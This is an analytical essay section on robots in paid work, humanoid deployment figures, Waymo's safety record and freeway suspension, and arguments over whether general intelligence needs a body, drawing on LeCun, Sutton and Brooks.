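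## Robots in use, and whether general intelligence needs a body

Dettmers expects robots to have little effect because factories are already automated and the remaining physical tasks are not worth automating. Employment and sales figures contradict most of this, although general-purpose robots did very little paid work in 2026. Some other critics of scaling argue that a machine can't become generally intelligent without experience of the physical world. The evidence for that is weak, and the best of it is about manual skill more than thought.

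### How much physical work is left

According to World Bank and International Labour Organization figures, farming and industry employ about half of the world's workers and produce about 30% of its output. Manufacturing alone produces about 15%. Services employ the other half, and many service jobs, such as nursing, cleaning and driving, are physical too. Dettmers may well be right that physical work is the largest part of the economy, at least by number of workers. But most physical work takes place outside factories, so automating every factory would still leave most of it to people.

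Factories are also far from fully automated. The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that they had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 469 in Germany and 1,066 in South Korea, according to figures that the International Federation of Robotics (2026) released in November. Bringing every country up to South Korea's level would take about seven times as many robots as today, and even South Korean factories have more than nine employees per robot.

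South Korea does offer Dettmers some support. Its factories have installed around 31,000 robots a year since 2019, with hardly any growth, perhaps because they have already automated most of what today's robots can do profitably. Dettmers also points to China's "dark factories", which need no lights because nobody works in them. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has run plants of this kind since about 2001. Other products have proved harder to automate. Tesla tried to automate much of the Model 3's final assembly but cut back in 2018, when its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the excessive automation a mistake.

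The amount people pay for a task is a fair measure of whether it is worth doing. People still work as home health and personal care aides because no machine can do the job. The United States has about 4 million of these aides, each earning around $35,000 a year. Their wages total about $140 billion a year, more than eight times the $16.7 billion that the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) gives as the yearly value of industrial robot installations worldwide.

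Dettmers's example of a dishwasher he can unload in two minutes is also a poor guide to household demand for robots. Manufacturers sold about 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, mostly for domestic chores, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Many people evidently pay to save a few minutes of vacuuming. The federation also counted almost 250,000 robots sold for professional services, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. Nearly all of these machines do one kind of job, which fits Dettmers's view that specialized robots beat general ones.

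Even his example of sewing is getting weaker. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Aitu's sewing robots separate pieces of fabric with 97% success and should pay for themselves in about 18 months. Separating fabric is much easier than attaching a sleeve, but a factory will evidently pay for a robot that does only part of the job.

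Dettmers, who worked in Germany's automation industry for three years, published a simple rule in January 2026 for deciding what to automate. A task is worth automating only if automation saves more time in total than it takes to set up. General-purpose robots could change that calculation by lowering the cost of setup. Suppose installing and programming a robot for a small job costs $100,000 and saves $20,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in five years. If the robot can learn the job from an hour of recordings and the cost falls to $20,000, it pays for itself in one year.

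He also warns against applying the rule too narrowly. He says Chinese manufacturers got ahead by automating tasks at a loss, because the experience made later automation profitable. The same reasoning could justify building general-purpose robots that lose money today.

### Humanoids in paid work

Most of the recent excitement about general-purpose robots concerns humanoids, which are shaped roughly like people. Humanoid shipments grew quickly in 2026, but market researchers disagree about how many of the robots went to work. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025. About 30% of those robots went into real work. In 2025, more than 85% had gone to performances, education, data collection and guided tours (IDC, 2026).

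An estimate in TechNode (2026) puts shipments in the same six months at only 19,100 but assigns more than 70% of them to industrial and commercial uses. That would be at least 13,400 working robots, compared with about 7,500 by IDC's figures. The difference is probably partly due to what counts as commercial use, since a robot that greets theme park visitors would qualify. Even the higher number is only about 4% of the industrial robots that factories install in six months. Many humanoids also still need people to steer them remotely, according to the International Federation of Robotics, so some of those at work are not evidence of what AI can do.

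Company accounts are more informative than shipment figures. Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit carries plastic boxes called totes, has one of the longest commercial records in the industry. In 2025 it had $1.8 million in sales and a $140 million operating loss (Crowe, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, 2026). Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies.

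Digit's best-documented workplace is the logistics company GXO's warehouse in Georgia. Robots there have moved more than 100,000 totes since 2024, and Agility lists three robots at GXO. If that took 500 days, the robots together moved about 200 totes a day. A person who takes 30 seconds per tote could move 200 in under two hours. Neither company has published the robots' speed or how often they need help.

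Agility also has an order worth more than $300 million for its next model, but GeekWire notes that this is a single three-year contract for 1,000 robots and depends on Agility meeting certain milestones. That works out at $100,000 per robot per year. If a warehouse worker costs $25 an hour including benefits, a robot working at human speed has to work 4,000 hours a year, or 77 hours a week, before it saves any money. GXO's chief executive has said that the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids but expects to in a couple of years. GXO still plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

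Factory use is similarly narrow. Robots from Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, and Figure then retired them. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to put humanoid robots into production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028.

Homes are harder still. Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and they completed the whole task in 56% of trials (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). With a model trained without the company's dataset of human behavior, the rate was 9%. Even at 56% per task, a robot asked to do three such chores would finish all of them only about 18% of the time.

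Dettmers is therefore right about the present, since specialized machines do nearly all paid robot work. His explanation is less convincing, because humanoids are slow, expensive and unreliable, which can explain the lack of demand for them even where the work is valuable.

### Driverless cars

Researchers have more data comparing robots with people on driving than on any other physical skill. Google began its driverless car project in 2009 and later made it a separate company, Waymo. By early 2020, Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and billions more in simulation. It opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix that October. A teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, or roughly 2,000 miles at 20 miles an hour, so Waymo had practiced about 10,000 times as much on real roads.

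Waymo expanded much faster once its cars could drive safely. Waymo (2023) described results from its first million miles without a driver in February 2023, and by the end of June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million, growing about fivefold a year on average. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the cars give more than half a million rides a week.

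The safety analysis by Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo adjusts the human crash rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports required by federal rules and publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. The serious crash counts are small, about 3 for Waymo where human drivers would have had about 58, but the difference is too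 large to be luck.

The human rates leave out freeways, where Waymo had problems. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from them. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department had already restricted the cars after similar incidents in May, and Waymo's corrections had not solved the problem. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

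The record supports Dettmers's point that the details of the physical world are expensive to learn. After 17 years and hundreds of millions of miles, Waymo's cars still made a mistake that most new drivers would avoid, and about six months of work on a known fault did not fix it. But the record contradicts any claim that the physical world is too complex for machines. Although the learning was slow, Waymo can copy the result to every new car, while each teenager has to learn to drive from the beginning.

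Driving is also an unusually demanding skill, because mistakes can kill people. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have a serious crash about once in 4.8 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least that safe, a company needs about 14 million miles without one. Testers need only an afternoon to measure how often a robot drops a towel. So the years that driving took are a poor guide to how long robots will take to learn to fold laundry, but a better guide for nursing or electrical work. Waymo also started long before pretrained robot models such as GEN-1, which needed only about an hour of robot data for each simple task.

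### Does thinking need a body?

Yann LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the world to produce human-level intelligence. In talks and posts since 2024, he has compared a young child's visual input with the training text of a language model:

1. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
2. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibers between them. At one byte per second per fiber, they carry 2 megabytes per second.
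3. The child has therefore taken in about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.
4. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of roughly 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

By this count, a child receives as much data through the eyes in four years as a model gets from most existing public text. An earlier version of the estimate assumed ten bytes per second per fiber, which makes the child's total ten times larger.

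The comparison counts bytes, and most of the bytes in vision repeat what came a moment before. Software can compress video by a factor of a hundred or more, but text only by a factor of a few. LeCun answers that repetition is useful, because a system can learn by predicting one part of its input from another. Even so, a model could get this kind of data without a body. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video, about 19,000 times the time a four-year-old has spent awake. LeCun himself proposes a model that learns how the world works largely by predicting what happens in video.

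People with disabilities are a more direct test. People born blind receive almost none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they learn to speak and reason normally. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that prevents many of them from ever crawling or walking, usually score in the normal range on intelligence tests. A defender of LeCun could reply that these people have other senses, and brains that evolved in moving bodies. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, under a hundred-thousandth of the visual data in the calculation, which is too little to store much detailed experience of the world. It may instead encode a better way of learning, which researchers could look for without building a robot.

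Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more concerned with how a system gets its data. Supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods able to exploit growing computing power beat methods based on human knowledge. But on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, Sutton called language models a dead end. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say next, while an animal learns what happens when it acts. In his view, an animal has goals, keeps learning throughout its life and discovers when it was wrong, whereas a system that only imitates people cannot check its beliefs this way.

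None of this requires a body. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver use AlphaProof, which learned by trying to prove mathematical statements, as an example of learning from experience. Language models now get similar practice from reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check. Sutton's demand for lifelong learning is harder to meet, because most models' parameters stop changing once training ends. A robot body would not fix that weakness in how they learn and remember.

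Models without bodies have helped prove major theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof in November 2026. Mathematics may be the subject that depends least on physical experience, but there is also evidence from protein design. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. About 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News (November 2026). Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and the proteins still had to be tested in a laboratory. These results make it hard to argue that advanced reasoning in general needs a body, though some narrower kinds of understanding might.

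### Touch and dexterity

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argued around 1990 that intelligence has to develop from a body's interaction with the world. His recent argument is narrower and has better evidence. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he writes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. Developers mostly train humanoids on images and movements, which record almost nothing of what the hand feels.

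Brooks cites an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a person lit a match in about seven seconds, but took nearly four times as long with numbed fingertips. Brooks adds that speech and image recognition succeeded only because engineers already had good ways to capture sound and pictures, and that they have nothing comparable for touch.

Generalist's results weaken this argument for simple tasks. Its robots learned mainly from recordings of images and hand movements, and they folded boxes and packed phones with 99% success. The person with numb fingers also eventually lit the match without being able to feel it. But buttoning a patient's shirt or finding a vein depends far more on touch, so success with boxes and phones is little evidence that robots can do such work.

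Unlike LeCun's argument, which is about thinking, Brooks's evidence is about physical action. A model could explain correctly how to light a match and still need touch data to do it with a robot hand. A shortage of touch data would therefore be an obstacle to AGI only under a definition like Dettmers's.

### Could AI without a body make robots cheaper?

AI that works only on computers could still lower the cost of robots, because it can write control software, build simulations and sort recordings. The International Federation of Robotics already credits easier programming with reducing the cost of deploying robots. But the savings on collecting data are limited. About $38 of the estimated $100 for a useful hour of teleoperation pays for the operator and the equipment, so eliminating every other cost would make the data only about 2.6 times cheaper.

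Learning more from each hour of data could save much more. In small language models, better data and methods have reduced the compute needed for a given result 1.9-fold a year. If AI researchers reduced the data that robots need at the same rate, the requirement would be about 600 times smaller after ten years. Goldberg's gap of 100,000 years would shrink to about 160 years of recordings, less than three times what GEN-1 has already used. Nobody knows whether robot learning can improve that fast, and the 1.9-fold figure measures savings in compute, not data. But AI agents are getting better at this kind of research, so progress on mental work could weaken Dettmers's argument about the price of robot data.

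Better software would do less to speed up manufacturing and safety tests. Agility had built only about ten of its newest robots by November 2026, in a plant designed for up to 10,000 a year. IDC expects worldwide shipments of humanoids to exceed 750,000 a year by 2030. At that rate, 100 million robots would take more than 130 years to build. The car industry makes about 90 million vehicles a year, so factories can produce complicated machines much faster, but expanding production takes years. These delays matter more to how soon robots could do much of the world's physical work than to whether AGI is possible, since a few sufficiently capable robots would demonstrate it.
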